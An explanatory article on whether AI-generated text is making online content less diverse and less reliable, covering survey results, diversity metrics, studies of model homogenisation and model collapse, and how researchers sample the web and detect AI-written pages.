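# Whether AI-written content lowers the quality and diversity of online information, and how researchers test it

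## What people fear AI text is doing to the web, and how the fears become testable

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of writing and produce fluent text on request. They had little presence on the open web until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone with a browser could use. Competing chatbots such as Claude and Gemini followed, and their output began to appear on ordinary web pages. Text is AI-generated if a model wrote all or nearly all of it, and AI-assisted if a person wrote it and a model edited it, or if the page mixes human and AI writing. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, estimated that by July 2026 one in ten English-language pages showed signs of AI writing or heavy AI editing. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third.

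Many people believe that AI text makes the web more uniform, blander and less reliable. To test this belief, researchers first have to break it into claims that could turn out to be false. They then estimate the AI share (the proportion of pages in a sample that contain AI-generated or AI-assisted text), measure diversity and quality, and check whether those measurements change as the share grows.

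### The Dead Internet Theory

Worries about a web without people are older than ChatGPT. In January 2021, a user named IlluminatiPirate started a thread on the forum Agora Road's Macintosh Cafe titled "Dead Internet Theory: Most of the Internet is Fake". According to Futurism's *Bots on Bots*, the theory holds that the internet died in 2016 or 2017 and that most of the "people" who seem to post and comment there are bots (automated accounts). Tiffany (2021) introduced readers of *The Atlantic* to the idea in *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*. She described Twitter accounts with similar names and pictures that posted slight variations on a line beginning "i hate texting" and collected between 16,000 and 48,000 likes apiece.

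In *The Dead Internet Theory*, Muzumdar, Cheemalapati and colleagues (2025) describe the full version of the theory, in which bots imitate people, algorithms generate much of the content, and corporations and governments steer it all for profit or control. As support, they cite estimates that bots account for 40% to 60% of web traffic. This is weak evidence about who writes the pages, since a search engine's robot that visits a page adds no text to it. They also report critics' replies that billions of people still talk to each other online and that the early internet had plenty of spam and scams too.

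The complaint that online text has become repetitive and synthetic is easier to test than the claim of secret coordination, which nobody can settle by reading web pages. The complaint has also held up much better than the rest of the theory since ChatGPT arrived, but it still combines several claims.

### Page quality, pool diversity and what readers meet

Someone who says AI is ruining the web may mean that individual pages are getting worse, that pages across the web are becoming more alike, or that readers come across less variety than they used to. One of these can happen without the others, as a toy example shows.

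Suppose ten people each publish a guide to the same city, and each guide recommends five places. Every guide includes the same two famous sights, and the other three places are the author's own finds, which appear in no other guide. Together the guides cover 2 + 30 = 32 places. Now all ten authors ask the same language model to improve their guides. The model fixes the prose, adds opening hours and replaces weak recommendations with well-reviewed ones, offering nearly the same replacements to everybody. If each guide ends up with the same four places from the model's list and one of the author's own finds, the ten guides now cover 4 + 10 = 14 places.

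Every guide has improved, so a visitor who reads only one is better off, but a visitor who compares all ten now finds fewer than half as many places as before. If a search engine had always sent nearly everyone to the same guide, most visitors would see as much variety as before, because that guide listed five places then and still lists five.

Media scholars made a similar distinction long before language models. In *Deconstructing the diversity principle*, Napoli (1999) divided media diversity into source, content and exposure diversity. Moe et al. (2020, *European Journal of Communication*) describe exposure diversity as the range of information and viewpoints people actually use, as opposed to everything available.

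People can encounter more or less AI text than its share of published pages would suggest. AI-generated articles do far worse in search than human ones, according to an analysis by the search-marketing firm Graphite reported in The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), so a count of published pages may overstate how much AI text people read. Exposure can also change while the pages stay the same, which a sample of web pages would not detect. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) compared 26,639 readers in a control group with 10,922 in a group that received AI answers to searches. When those answers were counted, 55.4% of the AI group saw something about a shared topic, compared with 36.9% of the control group. When only articles were counted, the AI group's share was 35.1%.

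### Turning likeness into a number

Counting places works for travel guides, but to compare web pages on every subject, researchers need a measure of similarity that does not depend on knowing what to count. The usual measure is based on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model called an encoder assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic.

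Suppose guide A has the embedding (3, 4), guide B has (4, 3) and recipe C has (4, −3). Cosine similarity compares the directions of two such lists. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the two lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is 5 for each list here. The similarity is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 for A and B, (12 − 12) / 25 = 0 for A and C, and (16 − 9) / 25 = 0.28 for B and C. The scale runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the lists point in the same direction.

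The mean pairwise similarity of a sample is the average similarity of all its pairs, which here is (0.96 + 0 + 0.28) / 3, or about 0.41. A higher figure means a less diverse sample. Ten guides make 45 pairs, but 10,000 pages make almost 50 million, so for large samples researchers usually average over a random selection of pairs.

Researchers can use this tool to look for the travel-guide effect. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. About a third, chosen at random, worked alone, while the rest could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for either one story idea or up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had had help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1% higher than unaided stories for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness,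 a measure of how publishable the story seemed. But the stories in both AI groups were more similar to their own group's average than the unaided stories were to theirs. With one idea on offer, the difference was 0.87 points on a 100-point version of cosine similarity, about a tenth of the 8.1-point range among the unaided stories.

Short fiction by paid volunteers is very different from typical web text, but the experiment assigned the AI help at random, so the help itself caused both changes. A newer experiment gives a sense of how the effect should grow as more people use the same model. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 answers per task in several arrangements, from people alone to the model alone. One task asked why the stars might be vanishing from the sky one by one. The human answers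 included an artist erasing an illusion, a huge cloud, and aliens feeding on the stars' energy. Three sample answers from the model all described something made of dark matter, or resembling it, drifting across the galaxy. Average quality rose with AI use, while diversity generally fell, most steeply where people copied the model's answer.

Nguyen and colleagues define diversity as the average difference between two answers drawn at random. If a fraction *x* of people use the AI, both answers come from people working alone with probability (1 − *x*)², both come from AI users with probability *x*², and otherwise the pair is mixed. So

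$$D(x) = (1-x)^2 D_{HH} + x^2 D_{AA} + 2x(1-x) D_{HA}$$

where *D*<sub>HH</sub> is the average difference between two unaided answers, *D*<sub>AA</sub> between two AI-aided ones, and *D*<sub>HA</sub> between one of each. Average quality, by contrast, moves in a straight line from the unaided level to the aided one.

This curve means that the diversity of the web as a whole may change little even when AI pages differ greatly from human ones. With invented values of 0.60 for *D*<sub>HH</sub> and *D*<sub>HA</sub> and 0.30 for *D*<sub>AA</sub>, AI texts are half as varied as human ones. If everyone used AI, diversity would fall from 0.60 to 0.30. At an AI share of 35%, it would fall only to about 0.56, because only about 12% of random pairs would consist of two AI texts. If AI texts differ from human texts more than human texts differ from each other, the first AI pages would even make the pool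 more diverse.

### Six hypotheses and their signals

The broadest attempt so far to test these fears on the web is *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Imperial College London, Stanford University and the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages. The team grouped complaints from online discussions of AI text by theme and turned them into six hypotheses. For each hypothesis, they chose a signal, a number that stands in for the feared effect and that anyone can compute from a sample of pages. They computed the signals on monthly samples of newly archived pages from August 2022 to May 2025.

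The table lists the six fears and the direction each signal should move if the fear is right. The last column gives the results of the same team's survey asking Americans whether they agreed.

| Hypothesis | The fear in plain words | Signal, and expected direction | Agree / neutral / disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic contraction | Fewer distinct ideas and viewpoints | Mean pairwise similarity of the pages' embeddings: up | 60.9 / 11.7 / 27.4 |
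| Truth decay | More false statements and invented facts | Share of factual claims that human checkers find refuted: up | 75.1 / 14.3 / 20.6 |
| Positivity shift | A sanitised, falsely cheerful tone | Share of pages that a program for judging sentiment labels positive: up | 72.0 / 15.3 / 12.7 |
| Epistemic islands | Answers without links to outside sources | Links per 1,000 words: down | 69.9 / 18.7 / 11.4 |
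| Entropy dilution | Longer texts with less in them | How far a compression program can shrink the text: up | 60.7 / 13.8 / 25.5 |
| Stylistic monoculture | One generic voice in place of individual styles | Average overlap between pages in their three-character sequences: up | 83.0 / 9.4 / 7.6 |

The compression signal works because a program such as Gzip stores a repeated passage once and then refers back to it, so padded and repetitive text shrinks more. The paper's results section divides the original size by the compressed size, which fits the table, but its methods section describes the reverse. The two sections also differ on style, with the results section mentioning style embeddings and the methods section describing the overlap of character sequences.

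Two of the six hypotheses, on ideas and on style, concern the diversity of the pool. The other four concern properties of individual pages, averaged over the sample. None of the signals measures how often people see a page, but one survey statement, on truth decay, is about what respondents encounter: "I am encountering factually incorrect information and hallucinations more frequently". A person can truthfully agree with that while the error rate across all new pages stays flat, because a random sample gives a page with no visitors the same weight as a page with a million. The padding statement is that texts are getting longer and emptier, but the compression signal relates only to emptiness.

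### What Americans believe

Dolezal and colleagues recruited respondents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and matched the sample to US adults by age, sex and ethnicity. They split the six statements across three questionnaires, each answered by about 300 people, which gave 903 responses from 853 people. Each person marked a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and the table combines all three levels of agreement.

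Most respondents agreed with each statement, from 60.7% for padding to 83.0% for a uniform style. With 300 people per question, the margin of error is about five percentage points, so the order of the middle items means little, but agreement was clearly higher for style than for the two lowest items. The percentages for false statements add up to 110%, so at least one is wrong. If only one is a misprint, agreement was either 75.1%, as printed, or 65.1%, which is still a majority.

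Belief in the harms varied with how often people used AI and how they viewed its effect on society. When neutral answers were excluded and the statements pooled, agreement was 88.3% among people who use AI infrequently and 76.2% among regular users. Agreement differed more by attitude, at 91.3% among people with a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and 71.1% among those with a favourable or neutral one. These percentages are higher than those in the table partly because they exclude neutral answers. The survey fits two explanations of the attitude gap equally well: people who dislike AI may see damage everywhere, or people may come to dislike AI after running into a lot of bad AI text.

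The levels of agreement may also be too high, because all six statements describe a change for the worse and survey respondents tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Reversing half the statements ("online writing styles are as varied as ever") would have shown how much of the agreement came from that habit. Still, habit alone can't easily explain agreement of around 80%, and it is fair to conclude that most American adults think something has gone wrong with online writing. Testing whether they are right requires examining the web pages themselves.

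### Correlation and chance

Each hypothesis predicts that its signal will move together with the AI share, which is usually measured with the correlation coefficient. Suppose that in four successive months the AI share is 0%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and mean pairwise similarity is 0.050, 0.054, 0.052 and 0.056. The averages are 15% and 0.053. For each month, the AI share's difference from its average is multiplied by the similarity's difference from its average. The four products are 0.045, −0.005, −0.005 and 0.045, and their sum is 0.08. Dividing this sum by the largest value it could have had, given how much each series varies (here 0.10), gives a coefficient of 0.8. A coefficient of 1 would mean that the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 that they lie on a falling one, and 0 that there is no straight-line relation.

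Four months could line up like this by luck. The p-value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, if the two series were unrelated. One way to calculate it is to try every order of the four similarity values. Of the 24 possible orders, 8 give a coefficient of at least 0.8 or at most −0.8, so the p-value is 8/24, or 0.33. The usual textbook formula, which assumes that the values follow a bell curve, gives 0.20. Researchers, including Dolezal and colleagues, conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. With 33 monthly samples, a coefficient has to reach roughly 0.34 to be significant.

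In their data, the signals for fewer distinct ideas and for a cheerful tone passed, and the other four did not. Those four failures are weak evidence that no correlation exists, because a test on 33 months would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about six times in ten. A pass does not establish causation, since the study measured only correlation, as The Decoder's *Researchers find AI text is making the internet more uniform* pointed out.

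### What makes a signal good

These tests are only as useful as the signal they measure. A good signal changes with the thing people fear and is unaffected by other changes.

Mean pairwise similarity can rise even when nobody writes any differently. Imagine a sample of five travel guides and five recipes, where two pages on the same subject have a similarity of 0.5 and two pages on different subjects 0.1. Of the 45 pairs, 20 share a subject, and the average is 0.28. If the next month's sample contains eight guides and two recipes, 29 pairs share a subject and the average rises to 0.36, an increase of more than a quarter. Page length can also distort the measure. Two long texts have more three-character sequences in common than two short ones, so a trend towards longer pages could be mistaken for a more uniform style.

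The signal for truth decay is more likely to fail on the first count. It registers claims that a checker can look up and refute. The Decoder noted that it misses vague or suggestive assertions, and these may well be common in AI text. If AI mostly adds sentences that nobody can check, readers would be right to feel that the web had become less reliable, but the signal would not change.

An easy way to catch some of these faults in advance is to test the signal on texts where the answer is known. A researcher could take a few hundred human-written pages and have a single model rewrite them all, with the same instructions to steer each page towards the same few points. If a signal for lost diversity doesn't change after that, it won't detect subtler losses on the web. The researcher could also compare a sample from 2020 with one from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the signal differs between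 them, it is picking up something other than AI, and the size of the difference suggests how large a later change must be to deserve attention.

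## Why AI-written text could narrow or worsen what is online

A correlation between the share of AI text online and a measure of quality or diversity doesn't establish the cause. AI text could make the web narrower or worse in five ways: models may repeat themselves, people who use them may write more alike, publishers may post large numbers of cheap pages, human contributors may leave, and new models may learn from the output of old ones. Each depends on a premise that could be false. Experiments provide direct evidence about the premises on models and their users, while the premises about publishers and volunteers rest more on reasoning about incentives.

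### Models give similar answers to similar requests

If thousands of people ask AI models for a page on the same subject and get similar answers, the pages will be similar even if nobody copied. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether models give similar answers, using 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. They collected 50 answers to each request from each of 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to one request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both produced "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

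Some of this similarity arises because the answers respond to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) paired answers from the original study that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, depending on how the team sorted the ideas. Jiang and colleagues had reported that 61% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, under a setting meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, but using 0.8 as the cutoff overstates how much.

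No one has yet measured how varied human answers to the same requests would be, which is the most important comparison. "Time is a river" appeared in 80.5% of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from newer models, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but didn't use them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

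How much models' responses have converged over time depends on the task. In *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) compared responses from 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026, always pairing models from different providers and measuring distance as one minus cosine similarity. The average distance for unusual uses of everyday objects fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. For ordinary open-ended requests, it fell only slightly, from about 0.34 to just above 0.32.

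In contrast, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that newer models repeat themselves more than older ones but, on most measures, don't resemble each other more. They studied five families of freely downloadable models, taking one release per family for each year from 2024 to 2026, and used 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure, and style and presentation. When they compared answers from the same model, 22 measures changed significantly over the period, 17 of them toward greater similarity. When they compared answers from different models, 21 changed significantly, 14 of them toward greater difference.

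The two studies agree where they overlap, since Qiu and colleagues also found that the embedding distance between models fell, by 10%. But when they matched answers sentence by sentence, the distance rose by 9.6%. On 90 pairs of answers, sentence matching correlated better with human judgements of meaning (0.61) than whole-text embeddings did (0.42), which is a reason to trust it more. However, the trend rests on 15 fairly small models, and larger commercial ones may behave differently. Counting measures also gives each one the same weight. The biggest divergence, 169%, was in how answers end, and people who paste an answer into a web page often delete its closing line.

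Greater repetition within models matters most if a few models write most of the pages. In the same study, two answers to one request had an average embedding distance of 0.101 if they came from the same model and 0.176 if they came from different models. If everyone used one model, pages answering that request would therefore be 0.101 apart on average. With three equally popular models, a third of pairs would share a model, and the average would be (0.101 + 2 × 0.176) / 3, or about 0.151.

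Most pairs of web pages, however, don't answer the same request. If one pair in a thousand did, halving the distance for those pairs, from 0.176 to 0.088, would lower the average distance for the whole web by less than 0.0001. Such repetition could make every search for a recipe or a travel tip feel the same and still barely change the mean pairwise similarity of a random sample of pages.

### How training narrows a model

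A language model starts as a base model, which learns to continue text by training on a huge collection of writing. Its output is about as varied as that collection. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers. Most also add preference training, in which raters choose the better of two answers and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, showed how this can erase minority tastes. Standard preference training maximises a reward, estimated from the raters' choices, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A number β sets the weight of the penalty. If a share *p* of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds of the trained model giving A are

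$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \frac{P_0(A)}{P_0(B)} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the starting model's probability. Suppose the starting model gives both answers equally often and 80% of raters prefer A. With β = 1 the odds would be 4 to 1, matching the raters. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1 the odds become 4<sup>10</sup>, about a million to one, so the model gives A 99.9999% of the time. Even a 55–45 split among raters would turn into 88–12. The formula describes the end point of perfect training, and real training stops short of it, but the push is always towards the majority's choice.

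Raters' own tastes add to the effect. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argued in *Verbalized Sampling* that people favour familiar text. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. When many answers would do, as with jokes or stories, this preference consistently shifts ratings towards the more familiar ones.

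Training stages other than preference training can also reduce variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the output diversity of Olmo 3, an open model, after each stage. The version that reasons step by step was fine-tuned on examples from just two other models. It lost 62% of the base model's semantic diversity in that stage and only another 4 percentage points in preference training. A version fine-tuned on broader examples lost 38%, then another 23 points in preference training. Both versions kept little more than a third of the original diversity.

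On story prompts, the finished models used a wider range of words than the base model, but their stories were much more similar to one another in meaning. Counting distinct words would therefore have wrongly indicated an increase in diversity. An AI judge preferred the finished models' stories in more than 97% of comparisons.

A single habit in a model's writing can come from specific training data. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's stock pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its later training data. Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model's writing less varied. In the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), models' output was less or more varied than the writing it was supposed to match, depending on the model and the data.

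### People who use AI produce more similar work

Writers who take only an idea from a model may still produce work that is more alike. In the story experiment by Doshi and Hauser, stories written with access to AI ideas were rated higher but were more similar to one another. Each participant wrote about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. Those with AI access could request three-sentence story ideas, but they could not change the request or paste the idea into their text. About 88% requested at least one. Their stories were about 5% closer to the AI ideas than unaided stories were, which suggests that the writers anchored on what they saw.

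The gains in quality went mainly to weaker writers. Before writing, participants listed ten words as different from each other as possible, a common test of creativity. Among low scorers, access to five AI-generated ideas raised ratings for novelty by 10.7% and for usefulness by 11.5%, which brought their stories level with those of high scorers. High scorers gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma in which each writer does better by using AI but the stories as a group become less varied. The experiment is limited because participants had no reward for standing out and could not steer the model, and because the similarity figures came from a single encoder.

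*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials without those limits. In one, 200 people wrote short stories; in the other, 400 wrote sales pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could chat freely with an OpenAI model, and the researchers promised bonuses for either originality or technical quality. Across seven encoders, AI-assisted texts were significantly more alike than unaided ones in 19 of 28 comparisons, so the effect also appears in a freer setting and with a wider choice of measures.

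The loss of variety also shrinks when people put more work into the text. The AI's first full drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the finished texts were. In the pitch trial, rewarding originality made AI-assisted pitches more varied on six of the seven encoders, though still less varied than the pitches people wrote alone. The differences in the story trial were in the same direction but were not significant. Writers who kept little of the AI's wording produced stories about as varied as unaided ones, but this comparison is only suggestive because the writers chose how much to keep.

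The web probably contains both kinds of user. A novelist looking for readers has good reason to be original, but someone who needs 500 product descriptions for a shopping site on a tight deadline will often publish the first drafts, which are the most alike.

Padmakumar and He ran an experiment, described in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, a preference-trained model. Essays by different authors became more alike with InstructGPT, a result *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) also reports. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* describes an experiment in which stories moved away from personal experience and towards fantasy, crime and science fiction as AI did more of the creative work. Individual stories also mixed more genres, an average of 4.07 when AI did the most and 3.45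 without it, so a single text can become more varied while drawing less on its author's own experience.

The effect may also reach people who write without AI. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) notes that people tend to match the tone of the language they encounter, so reading AI text could change how they write. The paper cites falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing. This is weak evidence that people's own writing has changed, because posts and papers that AI wrote or edited would produce the same decline.

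### Cheap text changes what gets published

Many websites earn advertising money from each visit, so a page is worth publishing if it earns more than it costs. Suppose a page on an obscure topic would earn $5 over its lifetime. No publisher would pay a freelance writer $50 for it, but a model might produce it for ten cents. At that price, a publisher would break even if one page in fifty earned $5 and the rest earned nothing.

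These prices are invented, but any large fall in the cost of writing has the same effect. Publishers produce pages that were not worth a person's time to write before, and these are rarely worth a person's time to check. Average quality can then fall even if no existing page gets worse. If a site has 900 pages that readers would rate 7 out of 10 and adds 600 that they would rate 4, its average drops to 5.8.

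The effect on diversity is harder to predict. Some of the new pages will cover subjects nobody had written about, and others will repeat popular articles that already exist in many versions. The incentive to publish also depends on people finding the pages. Graphite found that AI-generated articles do badly in search, so the profits may be smaller than publishers hope, and a publisher who loses money on the extra pages will eventually stop adding them.

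### Human contributors leave

Much of the most useful writing online comes from volunteers who answer strangers' questions. Someone with a programming problem used to post it on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, where the replies stayed public for others with the same problem. A chatbot answers that person in private, so nothing new appears on the web. New questions on Stack Overflow have fallen steeply since ChatGPT's release, but the site was already declining, so AI can't be the only cause.

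The damage depends on which contributions disappear. For example, a site might receive 800 routine questions and 200 unusual ones each month. If people take three-quarters of the routine questions and a tenth of the unusual ones to chatbots instead, the site is left with 200 routine and 180 unusual questions. The total falls by 62%, but the unusual share rises from 20% to 47%. A researcher who sampled the new pages might conclude that the site had improved, because the sample would omit the 20 unusual questions that were never posted.

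When human writers leave, the AI share also rises, even if the amount of AI writing stays the same. If a month's sample has 900 human pages and 100 AI pages, the AI share is 10%. If the human pages fall to 400 and the AI pages stay at 100, the share is 20%.

### New models train on AI text

Developers collect training text from the web, so AI-written pages can end up in the training data for later models. When models are repeatedly trained on other models' output, the text they produce can become less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

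Training models on AI-written text can eliminate rare ideas by chance. Suppose an idea appears in 1 of 100 human texts, and a model trained on them includes it in each new text with the same 1% probability. If the model writes 100 texts, the chance that none of them contains the idea is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. A second model trained only on those texts would then have no examples of the idea, and neither would its successors. An idea found in half of all texts would almost certainly survive, so rare ideas tend to disappear first. Real training collections are vastly larger, but they also contain ideas that appear only once or twice, which face similar odds of being lost.

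A model that favours the majority speeds up the loss. If preference training cuts the idea's chance of appearing in each text from 1% to 0.5%, the probability that none of the next 100 texts includes it rises to 61%.

Now suppose the developer keeps the original 100 human texts and adds the 100 AI texts. Even if none of the AI texts contain the idea, it still appears in 1 of the 200 texts, and a faithful second model has a 39% chance of using it at least once in 100 texts. Adding more AI text can make the idea rarer but can't remove it. The real web is closer to this case, since most old pages remain online and developers keep copies of them.

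*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (Guo, Shang and Clavel, 2024) reports that in earlier work, repeatedly training models on their predecessors' output steadily reduced variety in words, sentence structure and meaning, most of all in creative tasks. This shows that the process, known as model collapse, can happen, but it is much less clear whether it is happening to commercial models. Qiu and colleagues found growing repetition within newer models, but either model collapse or a change in fine-tuning would produce this, and their data can't separate the two.

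### How AI could widen the web

AI also lets people publish who otherwise would not, including those who write slowly, have dyslexia or are working in a second language. In the earlier example, ten AI-improved travel guides covered 14 places in total. If a local resident who could not have written a guide without AI now publishes an eleventh, with four of the usual places and one new one, the total rises to 15, even though her guide reads like the others. The large gains for weaker writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment make this plausible, but the experiment did not test whether AI leads more people to write, because everyone in it was going to write a story anyway.

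If a model only edits a text, the author's ideas may remain intact. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* summarises research by Sourati and colleagues in which the core content of texts stayed the same while their style became more uniform and less complex. This is one reason to measure semantic and stylistic diversity separately.

Users can also get more varied text by changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues asked models for several answers at once, each with an estimated probability, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as it was with direct requests. In *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), a plain request for the first chapter of a literary novel produced texts with an average similarity of 0.682. Giving the model a different author biography each time lowered the average to 0.580.

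However, more varied wording does not guarantee more ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked a model for original metaphors that avoided clichés, or had it play a startling poet, the answers spread out in embedding space and the most common idea made up a smaller share of them. But the effective number of ideas, a count that gives less weight to rare ones, did not change significantly. There is also little evidence that people learn these techniques on their own. In Jo and Raghavan's trials, participants with more AI experience kept more of the model's wording and produced more similar texts. Better chatbot defaults would probably increase the web's variety more than better-informed users would.

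### Telling the causes apart

These explanations can all be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about where a change should appear and whether human-written pages should change too.

| Cause | Distinctive prediction | Pages written without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Models repeat themselves | AI pages on the same subject converge, most where one model dominates | Unchanged |
| AI users converge | The same authors' pages grow more alike after they start using AI, less so where originality pays | Unchanged, unless habits spread to unaided writing |
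| Text becomes cheap | Page numbers jump on sites that live on advertising, while older pages keep their quality | Unchanged, but a smaller share |
| Contributors leave | Routine human posts disappear first, even on sites with no AI text | Fewer, with a different mix of subjects |
| Models train on AI text | Each generation of models loses more rare ideas, and loses them more slowly if developers keep human data | Unchanged |
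| New authors join | First-time authors add subjects and places that were missing before | Unchanged |

If people are picking up the models' habits, comparing AI pages with human pages from the same month would miss part of the harm, because both groups would be moving in the same direction. Comparing recent human pages with human pages from before ChatGPT would detect this change, but only if the detector used to identify human pages is accurate. If 5% of the recent pages it labels human were AI-assisted, those pages alone could make human writing seem to drift towards the models' style. A more convincing test would follow individual writers known to avoid AI and check whether their style changes as they read more AI text.

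## Estimating how much of the web is AI-written

Recent estimates of the AI share run from 10% to about 50%. They differ mostly in what they count: all pages or only new ones, every kind of page or only articles, any AI editing or mostly AI text. The remaining differences come from errors by detectors, programs that estimate from a text's wording whether AI wrote or edited it. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report that estimated AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, far more than even the highest recent estimate.

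### Sampling the web

Nobody has a list of every web page, so researchers sample from archives. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes a snapshot of the public web roughly once a month, averaging 2.7 billion pages. Each snapshot contains pages of every age, so researchers can use a random sample to estimate the AI-written share of everything online at that date. The Internet Archive keeps successive copies of pages and records when it first saved each address, so it is the better source for studying new pages.

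Common Crawl has little from the big social media platforms because crawlers, the programs that collect pages, can't get behind logins or into apps, and some sites block them. It also saves pages without running their code. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) points out that pages that assemble their text in the reader's browser arrive nearly empty as a result. Blocking could also bias the estimates. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than misinformation sites do. If the reputable sites also block Common Crawl, its snapshots lose human writing and the estimated AI share is too high.

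Dolezal and colleagues wanted new pages, so they used the Internet Archive. For each monthly sample, they aimed for 10,000 addresses that the Archive had first saved that month, and downloaded the oldest copy of each. They left out addresses more than three levels deep in a site and took at most one per host (roughly, one per website). They kept only the longest paragraph from each page, and dropped the page if that paragraph had fewer than 100 words or wasn't in English.

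With only one address per host, the sample describes sites rather than pages. Suppose the web consisted of an encyclopedia with 900 human-written pages and 100 small business sites with one page each, 40 of them AI-written. A random sample of pages would put the AI share at about 4%, while a sample of one page per host would put it at about 40%. The limit can also undercount AI text. He and Govindan found 18 sites on recipes, home and lifestyle that shared one advertising account and had published more than 290,000 posts between them. That network can contribute at most 18 pages to a month's sample.

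The minimum text length also affects the estimate, because detectors are unreliable on short passages and AI text is more common on long pages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, about 80 English words. In Common Crawl, 58% of captures qualified. AI text appeared in 30% of qualifying pages with at least 300 words, compared with 15% to 17% of shorter ones. Part of that difference may be an artefact, because the researchers assumed that the detector catches AI text equally well at every length. Even a 2,000-word article fails Dolezal and colleagues' rule if its paragraphs are short.

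These choices affect the estimate much more than random sampling error does. If 35% of 10,000 randomly chosen pages are AI-written, the margin of error is only about one percentage point.

### Working out when a page appeared

Many web pages are undated. Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots and found a publication date in the code of only 10% to 15% of them. Their estimate for pages published since ChatGPT's release covers only the dated pages, which probably include a larger share of news and blog posts, and a smaller share of product and contact pages, than the web as a whole.

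The date an archive first saved a page is available for every page, but the page may have appeared earlier. If a fifth of the pages in a "new" sample were old human-written pages that the archive discovered late, an AI share of 35% in the sample would mean a share of about 44% among the pages that are truly new.

A site's age is an even poorer guide to when its text was written. He and Govindan looked at 1,669 mostly AI-written sites that existed before 2023. About a third had been empty or inactive before ChatGPT and later became active with new content. HackySackGame.com, for instance, was a placeholder page in 2013 and later offered advice on injuries. Other sites shifted toward AI-written text while they were still active. Among 34,172 sites with pages from both before and after ChatGPT's release, 14% had later pages that looked clearly more machine-written than their earlier ones. When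 the team shuffled the dates at random, only 1% of sites showed such a change.

### How detectors work and where they fail

Detectors come in two main kinds. Binoculars, a free program, compares how predictable a text is to one language model with how predictable that model's own guesses are to a second model. AI text tends to be more predictable than human text, but human text that the models have memorised is also predictable. A system by He and Govindan that uses Binoculars labelled a site hosting the Bible as machine-written. Pangram was trained on many texts labelled as human or AI. Its commercial version estimates how much of a text is AI-generated, AI-assisted and human.

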